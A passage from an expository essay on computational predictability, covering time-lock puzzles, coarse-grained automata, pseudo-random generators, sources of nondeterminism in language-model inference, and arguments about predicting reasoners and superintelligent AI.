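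For a small example, start with 2, use the modulus 77, and square ten times. The first squarings give 4 and 16. The next gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 25. Squaring 25 gives 625, which leaves 9, and squaring 9 gives 81, which leaves 4. The whole sequence is:

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16.

So the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can get it without the intermediate steps. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024, because 2^10 = 1024. By Euler's theorem, 2 raised to the power (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77, so subtracting multiples of 60 from the exponent doesn't change the remainder. Since 1024 = 17 × 60 + 4, the answer is the remainder of 2^4, which is 16.

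With such small numbers, anybody could find the factors or notice that the remainders repeat every four squarings. A real puzzle uses a modulus with hundreds of digits, which its maker gets by multiplying two large secret primes. Nobody knows a feasible way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer, and the remainders take far too long to repeat. Extra computers help little because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker can still find the answer with a few thousand multiplications, however many squarings the puzzle requires.

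In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle, LCS35, to mark the 35th birthday of the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It required about 80 trillion squarings with a modulus of 616 digits, and he expected it to take about 35 years, even if the solver kept moving to faster computers. Bernard Fabrot solved it in April 2019, after about three and a half years on an ordinary desktop machine. Another group, led by Simon Peffers, had started only that spring with specially programmed hardware and was a few weeks from finishing. Rivest had underestimated how fast people could do each squaring, but as far as anybody knows, they still had to do all of them.

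The starting number, modulus and rule that determined the answer to LCS35 were all public. They also determined the two primes, and Fabrot lacked only a feasible way to compute them. So a person can know a program's initial state completely and have no usable shortcut, while whoever wrote the program has one. Outsiders' failure to find a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The formal definitions depend only on whether a shortcut exists, not on whether anyone can find it. For any fixed modulus, a program with the modulus's prime factors written into it gives the answer quickly for every number of squarings, so under them the process is not irreducible. The same process can also look easy or hard to predict depending on how we describe it. According to Zwirn's 2013 paper, Reisinger and colleagues restated a game with easily predictable rules in an equivalent form that appeared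 irreducible.

### Predicting the large scale without the detail

We may not need every detail of a process. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some automata have predictable large-scale behaviour even though their fine detail appears to have no shortcut. They used a method called *coarse-graining*, in which they divided the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell according to a fixed table, and looked for a simpler rule that the new cells obey exactly.

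Rule 146 shows how this can work. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. The individual cells form an irregular pattern if the starting row is irregular. But suppose we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block "solid" if all its cells are black. Checking the possible cases shows that three adjacent cells can all become black only if they and the cell on each side of them were all black. So after three steps, a block is solid only if it and both neighbouring blocks were solid before. Solid blocks therefore follow Rule 128, under which a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black too.

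Rule 128 is easy to predict. Any stretch of black cells loses one cell from each end at every step, and no new stretches form. Stretches of black cells shrink the same way under Rule 146, so one that starts with 1,001 cells will be three cells long after 499 steps, whatever the rest of the row looks like.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-graining method worked for many rules, including a universal one. Zwirn notes that some automata, such as Rule 30, seem impossible to coarse-grain, but we can still estimate some of Rule 30's large-scale features. MathWorld's *Rule 30* reports that row n has very close to n black cells, or about half the row. This is an observed pattern, not an exact rule, but it is enough for a good guess at the count in row 1,000,000.

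If a program's conclusion depends on an average over many parts of the computation, we may be able to predict it without following each part. But the conclusion may depend on a single cell, and then an accurate description of the large-scale pattern may not help at all.

### Weak emergence

Philosophers use the word "emergence" for large-scale behaviour that seems to be more than the sum of a system's parts. Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) defines a form of it that involves no mysterious new forces. A large-scale feature is *weakly emergent* if it is fully determined by the rules for the parts, the system's starting conditions and any outside influences, but we can derive it from them only by simulating the system step by step.

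A possible example is Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of squares that all start white. It turns one way on a white square and the other way on a black one, changes the square's colour, and moves forward. Its path looks random for about 10,000 steps, after which it repeats a pattern of 104 steps that takes it away in a straight line. Nobody knows how to derive this from the rule without simulating the ant. But once we have simulated the first 10,000 or so steps, we can calculate where the ant will be after 10^30 steps. For a grid that starts all white, the simulation also proves that the pattern continues forever, because the ant keeps moving into untouched squares where the same 104 steps must recur. This contradicts Zwirn's claim that nobody can prove it. It is not known whether the ant ends up repeating this pattern from every starting arrangement with finitely many black squares.

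One objection to Bedau is that emergence, defined this way, depends on what the observer knows rather than on the system itself. A feature seems to require simulation because we have not found a better method, and a cleverer mathematician might find one.

Bedau replies that his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone later finds a shortcut, the feature was never weakly emergent, and we were mistaken to think it was. Zwirn defends a similar view by distinguishing surprise from irreducibility. A being that could work through thousands of steps in an instant might not find the ant's behaviour surprising, but if the process is irreducible, it would still have to go through them.

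This answers the objection, but it makes weak emergence very hard to establish. We would have to show that no derivation avoids simulation, and for the ant and Rule 30 we know only that nobody has found one that does.

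## Determinism, pseudo-randomness and real chance

A program may print a number that nobody foresaw because nobody knew its initial state. Many games, for example, use the time on the computer's clock at launch as a starting number. Or we may know the initial state but not have worked out what follows from it, as with the Goldbach program. The program may also read a physical device, such as a radiation counter. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nothing fixes the device's results in advance, so nothing we could find out or compute beforehand would give us the number. The outputs can look equally random in all three cases.

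### Chaos and exact starting data

A system is *chaotic* if small differences between starting states grow roughly exponentially. A simple example is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part, which turns 0.3 into 0.6 and then 0.2. Suppose a physical quantity follows this rule and we measure it as 0.142857, give or take half a millionth. The possible error doubles at each step. After 20 steps it is more than half the range in either direction, so we can't use the measurement to work out where the system is. Each extra decimal place of accuracy lets us predict only three or four more steps.

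Suppose a program follows the same rule but starts from exactly 1/7 and stores fractions exactly. Its values are 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 and so on, repeating every three steps. After 10^30 steps it will be at 2/7, because 10^30 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The rule is still chaotic, but there is no error for it to magnify. A chaotic program may also be hard to predict because there is no shortcut to its later values, but this is a separate problem from the growth of errors.

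Most programs round their fractions. In the usual 64-bit format, a computer that starts this rule from 1/7 reaches exactly 0 after 54 steps, because each doubling uses up one of the stored binary digits. The result is wrong, but it is the same every time. A program that rounds is still deterministic, as long as the computer always rounds in the same way.

### A weak generator

Programs that need random numbers usually get them from a *pseudo-random generator*, a rule that turns a short starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence. Here is a weak one:

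x′ = 5x + 3 (modulo 16),

where "modulo 16" means that we keep only the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10. It goes through all 16 possible numbers before repeating, so each is equally common, but odd and even numbers alternate.

An observer who knows only that the rule has the form ax + c modulo m can work out the rest from these six outputs. The differences between successive outputs are −1, −5, 7, 3 and −1. The constant c cancels when we subtract, so each difference is a times the one before, modulo m. If d, e and f are three differences in a row, then d × f and e × e both equal a × a × d × d modulo m, so d × f − e × e is a multiple of m. For these outputs, d × f − e × e takes the values −32, −64 and −16, whose largest common divisor is 16. Since m divides 16 and must be larger than the output 11, m is 16.

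Multiplying −1 by a gives −5, so a = 5. The first step took 7 to 6, so c = 6 − 5 × 7 = −29, which is 3 modulo 16. The next output is therefore 5 × 10 + 3 = 53, which is 5 modulo 16.

### The next-bit test

In 1982 Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proposed a much stricter standard. Take a generator that turns a random seed of n bits into a longer sequence of bits. It passes the *next-bit test* if every feasible program that sees the first i bits, for any i, guesses the next one correctly with a probability of at most

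1/2 + ε(n),

where ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. "Feasible" means that the program's running time is at most some fixed power of n. Whoever writes the guessing program may know the generator's code, and only the seed is secret.

Andrew Yao proved in the same year that a generator that passes this test also passes every other feasible test. Suppose some test outputs "generated" more often for the generator's L bits than for L coin flips, by a margin δ. Consider mixed sequences, whose first i bits come from the generator and whose other bits are coin flips. As i goes from 0 to L, the rate of "generated" rises by δ in total, so for some i, one more generated bit raises it by at least δ/L. We can then predict that bit. We guess it by flipping a coin, fill in the later bits with coin flips and run the test. If it outputs "generated", we keep our guess, and otherwise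 we reverse it. The result is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ/L.

Nobody has proven that any generator passes the next-bit test, and if P = NP, none does. Deciding whether any seed produces a given sequence is a problem in NP, because running the generator on a seed quickly checks whether it does. If P = NP, a fast algorithm can solve this problem. That algorithm would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, because no seed produces most coin-flip sequences that are a few bits longer than the seed. A proof that good generators exist would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which is still an open problem.

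Even P ≠ NP may not guarantee that good pseudo-random generators exist. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that they exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, except for a tiny fraction of inputs. Blum and Micali based their generator on a likely candidate. It is easy to compute the remainder when g^x is divided by a large prime, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover x from that remainder on an ordinary computer.

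In practice, people use generators such as ChaCha20, a stream cipher that Daniel Bernstein published in 2008. A stream cipher encrypts a message by combining it with pseudo-random bits. ChaCha20 mixes a secret 256-bit key with a block number in 20 rounds of simple operations, producing 512 bits at a time. No one has proved that it is secure. People trust it because cryptographers have attacked it for years and broken only versions with far fewer rounds.

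Someone without the key would have about 10^77 keys to try. Someone with the key can compute the billionth block without computing the ones before it, because the block number is one of the inputs. The maker of a time-lock puzzle has a similar shortcut. Pseudo-random output is therefore not evidence that a program is computationally irreducible.

### Turing's Manchester program

Turing gave an early example of a program that is unpredictable only to someone who sees nothing but its outputs. His program for the Manchester computer used 1,000 units of storage. Given a 16-digit number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for an untried number. He was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because nobody has found complete laws of human behaviour. The program followed exact laws that no amount of observation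 seemed likely to reveal.

Anyone who had the program's text could work out every reply. In one sense, an observer with only the replies would soon have enough information to do the same. If Turing's units were binary digits, there are at most 2^1000 programs of this size, or about 10^301. Each reply is one of 10^16 possible numbers, so about 20 replies would usually rule out every program that behaves differently. But testing all the candidates would take an impossible amount of computation.

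With unlimited computing power, the same approach works against any pseudo-random generator. Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues (2014), in *Implications of computer science principles for quantum physics*, describe an eavesdropper who sets a limit on running time and lists all programs that stay within it. At each stage, the eavesdropper finds the first program that reproduces all the bits so far and guesses the bit that program outputs next. Every wrong guess eliminates at least one program, so if the true program is on the list, the eavesdropper makes only finitely many mistakes, but never knows which was the last. This does not contradict the next-bit test, which covers only feasible predictors.

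Bendersky and colleagues also show how to tell which of two sequences came from a computer and which from real coin flips. We look for a program that reproduces the first kℓ bits of either sequence, where ℓ is the program's own length in bits. There are only 2^ℓ programs of that length, and each has a chance of 2^(−kℓ) of matching kℓ coin flips by luck. If k is large, the sequence that gets a match is almost certainly the computer's. This search is far too slow to use in practice. If we had only one sequence, the search might never end, so it could not confirm that the sequence was random.

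### What real chance would change

If a program can read real coin flips, its initial state no longer determines which run happens, only how likely each run is. A program that flips 100 coins and prints the number of heads has about an 8 per cent chance of printing 50, and about a 96 per cent chance of printing something from 40 to 60. We can calculate these probabilities without running the program, but nobody can know more about the result in advance, however powerful their computer.

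A program that makes real use of chance may still have a predictable conclusion. The Miller–Rabin test for primes picks numbers at random and uses each one to look for evidence that n is not prime. If n is an odd number that is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible picks reveal this. After 50 picks, the chance of missing it is at most 4^−50, which is less than one in 10^30. If n is prime, the test never gives the wrong answer. So anyone who knows whether n is prime can predict the program's conclusion without knowing which numbers it will pick.

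Could coin flips help to answer undecidable questions? Suppose that a program P used them to answer every halting question, and was right with a probability of at least 2/3 each time. The following deterministic program would then solve the halting problem:

```
1. Let k be 1.
2. Run P for k steps with each of the 2^k possible
   sequences of k coin flips.
3. If more than half of these runs have given the same
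   answer, print that answer and stop.
4. Add 1 to k and go back to line 2.
```

No more than a third of the sequences can give a wrong answer, and once k is large enough, more than half give the right one. The program would therefore always stop with the right answer, which is impossible, so P cannot exist. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved a general version of this result in 1956. The one exception is a coin whose bias is a number that no program can compute, because flipping the coin many times reveals that number's digits.

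Coin flips might still make programs faster. BPP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program with coin flips can answer with an error rate of at most 1/3, in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the question's length. Many experts expect that BPP equals P, the class of questions that deterministic programs can answer within the same kind of step limit. Removing the coin flips would then cause only a moderate slowdown. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a deterministic program that tests whether a number is prime within such a limit.

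Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that BPP equals P if some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits (fixed networks of logic gates, one for each length of question). They used such a hard problem to build a generator whose seed is only some multiple of log n bits long, short enough for a program to try every seed. The deterministic program runs the coin-flipping program once with each seed and takes the majority answer. If the majority were wrong, the coin-flipping program would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips. They showed that any test that can do this leads to a small circuit for the hard problem, which by assumption has none.

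Most experts believe that such hard problems exist, but nobody has proven it. The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer that most sequences of coin flips lead to. It doesn't help predict the output of a program that prints the flips themselves.

### Why language models fail to repeat themselves

A language model gives every candidate token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In principle, it is deterministic if it always picks the most likely token or picks at random with a known seed. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes only the random choices, not the numerical errors in the probabilities. Even at a "temperature" of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the same question can get different answers.

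The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order of addition can therefore change the total, and a language model does billions of additions.

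According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, the order of addition usually changes between runs because the batch size changes. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. Many people have instead blamed the parallel parts of a graphics processor, which may finish in a different order each time. But the analysis found that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result a thousand times in a row.

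So real chance plays no part in this explanation. The server's output is fixed given all the requests, but each user sees only one of them. The others are initial data that the user does not know.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that even without batching, when every request was sent alone, answers could change if the server reused stored work from an earlier request. Reusing that work changes how many tokens the model processes at once, which changes the order in which numbers are added.

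### How far the answers diverge

Thinking Machines Lab gave the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

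One changed token is usually enough to change the rest, because the model computes each new token from the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then in changing batches. In the requests they plotted, the outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most diverged almost immediately.

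The effect is greatest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of text before answering. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models and two others, always taking the most likely token. They ran the models on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit format BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. For the two non-reasoning models, accuracy on this set varied by less than two points.

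On another set of mathematics problems, the same reasoning model's answers diverged for over 90 per cent of the problems in BF16, but for only 2.2 per cent in the 32-bit format FP32. Some of this variation is between different machines, so it does not show that one machine would give different answers on repeated runs. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested gave exactly the same output every time on identical hardware within one number format. Switching between two 16-bit formats changed between 49 and 100 per cent of the outputs, depending on the model and task.

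These changes happen mostly where two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one set-up. In another set-up, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Du and colleagues looked at 59 diverging outputs from a small model, and in 30 of them the top two scores were exactly equal at the step they measured.

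Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities themselves, in 50 runs for each combination of four models, four types of processor and several batch sizes. They found that probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The formula for turning scores into probabilities explains this. With two candidates, a small change s in the gap between their scores changes the probability p by about

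p × (1 − p) × s.

This is 0.25s if p is 0.5, but only about 0.01s if p is 0.99. Fu and colleagues suggest that we could therefore estimate how fragile an answer is from a single run by looking for close calls.

This resembles chaos in physics. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside two models. Rounding removed most of these changes, but a few caused sudden jumps in the model's internal numbers. The average ratio of output change to input change ran from hundreds of thousands to millions, but the input changes were so tiny that the output changes were still small. When the top tokens were nearly tied, though, such jumps repeatedly changed which one was most likely.

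*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) tested what happens when rounding differences can build up, by feeding a model's output back into it without first reducing the output to a single token. In an exploratory test on 128 additions, rounding differences changed 47 per cent of a small model's answers. When the experimenters removed the difference before every step, so it could not carry over, only 0.8 per cent changed.

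Two outputs can differ in text but have the same conclusion. Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a set of programming tasks, of which it solves about half. Only 26.2 per cent of its outputs were identical in the two formats, but for 97.6 per cent the code either passed the tests both times or failed both times. Conclusions were less stable on school mathematics problems, where changing the format switched 19 per cent of the same model's answers between right and wrong.

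### What exact repetition costs

Using FP32 throughout makes divergence rare, but Yuan and colleagues say it doubles memory use and running time. They propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which needs 34 per cent less memory than full FP32. Du and colleagues recalculate only the final scores, and only when the top two are nearly tied. This adds less than 4 per cent to the running time, but it is a partial remedy and stops working for batches of eight or more.

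Fixing the order of addition makes results exactly repeatable on a given machine, but slows the program. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 26 seconds normally and, after some improvements, 42 seconds with the order fixed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34 per cent. Gond and colleagues point out that the slowdown may affect every request in a batch. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole system slowed from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their alternative generates text the fast way, recalculates it in a fixed order and goes back if the two results differ. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back.

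The slowdown from determinism seems to be shrinking. *CoRun* (2026) controls batch sizes instead of rewriting all the software, and reports 15 to 324 per cent more output than the fixed-order method. The Chinese company DeepSeek claims in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its fixed-order software has minimal overhead. *Vosti* (2026) offers a formal proof that, under stated assumptions, each request gets the same answer whatever else the server is doing.

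If a system's runs repeat exactly, an auditor who has the model, the software, the same type of hardware, the question and any seed can replay an answer and check that the operator reported it truthfully. A second copy of the system could produce the answer before the first receives the question. But the copy would still generate every token in turn, since each depends on those before it, and a slightly different question would need a new run. Turing's Manchester program was also perfectly repeatable, yet a long list of its past replies would not have helped anyone predict the next one.

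## Predicting a reasoner that is smarter than the predictor or can react to the prediction

A copy of a deterministic program gives the same answer as the original if both start with the same data. But if we tell the original what its copy answered, it has data that the copy did not have, and it may answer differently. The following program always does:

```
1. Read the prediction.
2. If it is "left", print "right".
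3. Otherwise print "left".
```

Nobody can give this program a correct prediction of what it will print, yet it is very easy to predict. If we see someone type in "left", we know that it will print "right", and we can write this down on a piece of paper that the program never reads. The prediction we type in is part of the program's initial state. Determinism guarantees one definite output for each prediction we might enter, but it does not guarantee that any output will match the prediction that led to it. (The diagonal argument uses a similar program, which computes the prediction about itself instead of reading it.)

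### The debate about human choices

People can react to predictions too. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper suggested that paradoxes like Gödel's can prevent a system from predicting its own future behaviour. In 1960 Donald MacKay argued that a free choice is logically indeterminate for the person who makes it, even if the brain is a machine. Suppose an observer works out from the state of your brain what you will choose. If you came to believe the forecast, your brain's state would change, and the calculation might no longer apply. The forecast can still be correct if the observer doesn't tell you about it.

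Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, claimed that keeping a prediction secret does not always make correct prediction possible. He imagined a person who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option they choose, and who knows all the predictor's data and can do the same calculations in time. If the data implied that this person would go left, they could work this out and go right. Scriven concluded that the data must imply either a false prediction or none at all, so the predictor has no correct prediction to keep secret.

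Scriven argued that a third person watching both the chooser and the predictor could predict the choice only if the chooser does not know the third person's data or does not care about proving that person wrong. He admitted that a chooser with n options can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong. If there are only two options and two predictors disagree, one of them will be right.

A year later, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser, whom they call the avoider, can both do enough calculation. The predictor must be able to finish the prediction, because otherwise the failure shows only that this predictor was too slow. The avoider must be able to duplicate the prediction. But the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts that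 is enough for both.

Suppose, for example, that the predictor and the avoider can each find out what the other will do only by simulating the other's whole calculation, which takes more steps than the calculation itself. If the predictor takes p steps and the avoider takes a, the predictor needs p > a and the avoider needs a > p, so they cannot both finish. The predictor is right if the avoider runs out of time. If the predictor runs out of time, a predictor allowed more steps could still have succeeded.

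So for every predictor there may be an avoider whom that predictor cannot predict. Scriven wanted to prove the much stronger claim that there is an avoider whom *no* predictor can predict. Lewis and Richardson argue that letting the avoider calculate for as long as necessary before choosing does not establish this claim, because if an unlimited avoider is possible, so is an unlimited predictor, and then neither would ever stop calculating. Two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma that each run the other before choosing would also never stop.

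They also point out that reversing a prediction doesn't help the predictor, because the avoider duplicates the predictor's final prediction, however many reversals come before it.

Their objection seems decisive for deterministic programs with a step limit. We can run a copy of such a program on the same data until it chooses, and the original will make the same choice even if it was written to defy predictions. Scriven's conditions rule out this kind of prediction only because they assume that the avoider can always calculate enough to keep up with the predictor.

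### Announced forecasts that come true

A public forecast can be right even if people react against it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in 1954. Suppose a pollster forecasts what share of a town will vote for a new road, and support falls when the forecast is high because supporters think they can stay at home. If the pollster announces a share p, the actual share will be

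0.8 − 0.5p.

If the pollster announces 80 per cent, the road gets 40 per cent, and if the pollster announces 40 per cent, it gets 60. The announced share, p, matches the result only when p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives 1.5p = 0.8, or p ≈ 0.533 (53.3 per cent).

A forecast that comes true when announced is called a *fixed point* of the response. A pollster who knows the response can find this one by repeated correction. Starting from 80 per cent, the formula gives 40, 60, 50, 55 and so on, halving the error each time.

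A fixed point always exists if the response is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. The result cannot be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so the two must be equal at some p from 0 to 1.

This argument does not apply to a yes-or-no response, which has no values in between. A contrarian who always does the opposite of the forecast has no fixed point. Someone who ignores forecasts has one, and someone who always follows them has two. When there are two, the forecaster partly decides what happens. For instance, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause its customers to withdraw their money, which makes it fail, although it would have survived if the forecaster had said it was safe.

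A contrarian can also defeat a forecast that gives only a probability, but only with a response that jumps as the forecast changes. For example, the contrarian can always go right if the forecast for "left" is at least 50 per cent, and always go left otherwise. Scriven thought that if the predictor says someone will choose certain options r per cent of the time, that person can defeat the forecast by choosing them (100 − r) per cent of the time. But this strategy has a fixed point at 50 per cent, so the predictor can announce that number and be right.

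A fixed point is a forecast that comes true when the program is given it. If the program always stops and there are only finitely many possible forecasts, we can look for fixed points by running it once with each forecast. This tells us which forecasts, if any, we can safely announce, but it takes at least as much work as running the program.

### Foreseeing one's own decision

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers programs that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit T, and counts silence as "no". We can find out what any of these programs will answer by running it for time T. But Lloyd proves that any general method for predicting them must sometimes take longer than T. The proof uses the same diagonal argument as the time hierarchy theorem.

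A reasoner that can simulate any program, including itself, therefore has no general way to learn its decisions before it makes them. Lloyd argues that we feel free because, even if our decisions are determined in advance, we do not know what they will be until we finish deciding.

Lloyd's own example shows that the theorem can only partly explain why people feel free. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu at length, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos as always. He felt free even though his wife already knew what he would order, and the theorem does not rule out predicting a decision by a shortcut like hers. Whether the feeling of freedom comes from not knowing one's decision is also a question for psychology, which no theorem about programs can settle.

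Lloyd proposes a test of four questions. Do I make decisions? Do I make them by a process that a computer could simulate in principle? Can I at least partly model my own behaviour and that of others? Can I predict my own decisions? He says anyone who answers "yes" to all four is lying. That claim is too strong unless the last question means *all* my decisions, because people who have taken the same train to work for years can usually predict that they will take it tomorrow.

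The theorem is also about the number of steps in a computation, not how many seconds they take. So it does not rule out a computer Lloyd imagines, which simulates someone's brain faster than the brain works and announces the person's decision before the person makes it.

### Whether a predictor must contain the reasoner

A prediction made by simulating someone's brain may in a sense involve a second copy of that person. In *Free Agency and Determinism*, Krumm and Müller (2023) ask whether every accurate predictor must involve such a copy, however long it takes.

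They imagine a cook called John, who chooses his breakfast each morning according to his mood and memories. One morning he thinks of his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Suppose physics is deterministic and, the evening before, a machine scanned John and his apartment in perfect detail. A computer locked in a safe then used the scan to predict what he would eat, and when we open the safe, we find it was right. Does this mean John's thoughts that morning made no difference?

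Krumm and Müller say that whether John is the source of his decision depends on how the computer got the answer. If the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts about his wife, then the safe contained another version of John, and we can still call him the source. If it could get the answer by some unrelated method, John might have reason to worry. Krumm and Müller conjecture that many processes are the source of their outputs in this sense, because a universal machine can typically reproduce those outputs only by going through each process step by step.

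The conjecture cannot hold for every program. An earlier version of the paper, *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), describes a program that computes an enormous prime number and then halts without outputting anything. A universal machine could have a special rule that recognises this program and halts at once.

It is also hard to define what it means for one computation to contain another. A natural definition is that a simple rule can read the program's successive states off the predictor's states, but by this definition a machine that only counts steps would contain every program, including John. The rule could read the number of steps t from the machine, itself run the program for t steps and report the result. Krumm and Müller show that such a rule can be simple in the sense that it runs quickly relative to the size of its input.

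The opposite problem arises with a predictor that simulates the program step by step but encrypts nearly all of its working memory. This predictor does contain the program, but no simple rule could extract the program's states, because decrypting them takes too long. Krumm and Müller therefore suggest using rules that preserve structure, so that similar states of the program correspond to similar states of the predictor. They have not found a satisfactory definition of "similar", so the conjecture is not yet precise enough to prove or refute.

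### A program that consults its own verifier

A predictor can say "don't know" about a contrary program instead of giving a wrong answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, argue that this has a drawback for AI systems. They call a system *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer, and *trusted* if some people assume it is accurate. They call it *human-level* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

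The simplest version of the proof takes a deterministic system A that always finishes, and asks it about this program:

```
1. Ask A whether this program always stops.
2. If A answers "yes", loop for ever.
3. Otherwise stop.
```

If A answered "yes", the program would never stop, and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore cannot answer "yes", so the program does stop. As with the halting checker and the program Q, people who trust A can work this out, but A cannot give that answer.

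Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit, which does not depend on programs that might run forever. For any number T, they write a program that calls A to predict whether the program will still be running after T steps. If A outputs "yes", the program stops immediately, and otherwise it loops forever. An early "yes" would therefore be wrong, because the program would stop before T. So A has to output "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program will still be running after T steps, however large T is.

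Another version allows A to give probabilities. Suppose that A always finishes, and that any probability it gives for a program halting or not halting is within 0.25 of the true value. Then some program provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but A never gives a probability for it.

The proofs seem sound, but the result depends heavily on the definition of "human-level". Under this definition, a system that solved every problem in science and failed only to predict a program written to do the opposite of its prediction would not count as human-level. By the same standard, a human mathematician could be below human level. Suppose a program asks a mathematician called Anna whether it will stop, then loops for ever if she says "yes" and stops otherwise. If Anna never makes mistakes, she cannot say "yes", but colleagues who trust her can see that the program will stop.

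A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could work out that the program stops, just as a human could, because the program reacts only to A's answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows that a predictor cannot answer every question about programs that have access to its answers. They say the result concerns the worst case, and that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem therefore does not limit how useful such a system could be. They also distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human minds can do things no machine can.

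### Whether prediction requires equal intelligence

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that we cannot precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if we know its final goals and it never learns of our prediction. He gives a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

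It is plausible that anyone who can predict a reasoner's decisions can also make them. If you could always predict a chess champion's moves, you could play like a champion by making the moves you predicted. But you might need help to do it. Suppose you secretly ran a copy of a chess program to predict its moves. You would predict every move correctly, and by playing those moves you would win as often as the program does. This would not make you as smart as the program, because it would be doing the thinking for you.

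The next step in the argument is that anyone who can make the same decisions must be equally smart. This is reasonable if the person works out the decisions unaided, across a wide range of problems, and as quickly as the system does. But one can often predict a decision from facts about the decider, without solving the decider's problem. Lloyd's wife could know what he would order without weighing up the menu. Someone might similarly know that a program always opens a chess game by moving the king's pawn.

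A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, but people may still be able to predict some of its decisions. For example, if a superintelligent player can win at noughts and crosses by completing a row, a child can predict the move.

A weaker version of the argument seems correct. If a system makes better decisions than any unaided person could, no unaided person can predict all of them, because anyone who could would be able to decide equally well. This does not rule out predictions by people with computers, or unaided predictions of most individual decisions. Yampolskiy himself accepts that we may be able to predict a system's behaviour statistically, and do better than random guessing.

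He nevertheless concludes that AI can never be completely safe because it is unpredictable. This does not follow, because we may be able to guarantee what matters without knowing an AI's exact actions. The proofs about seL4 hold whatever the programs running on it do. Similarly, a programmer can prove from a chess engine's code that it outputs only legal moves, even if nobody can predict which ones.

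### Predicting the victory without the moves

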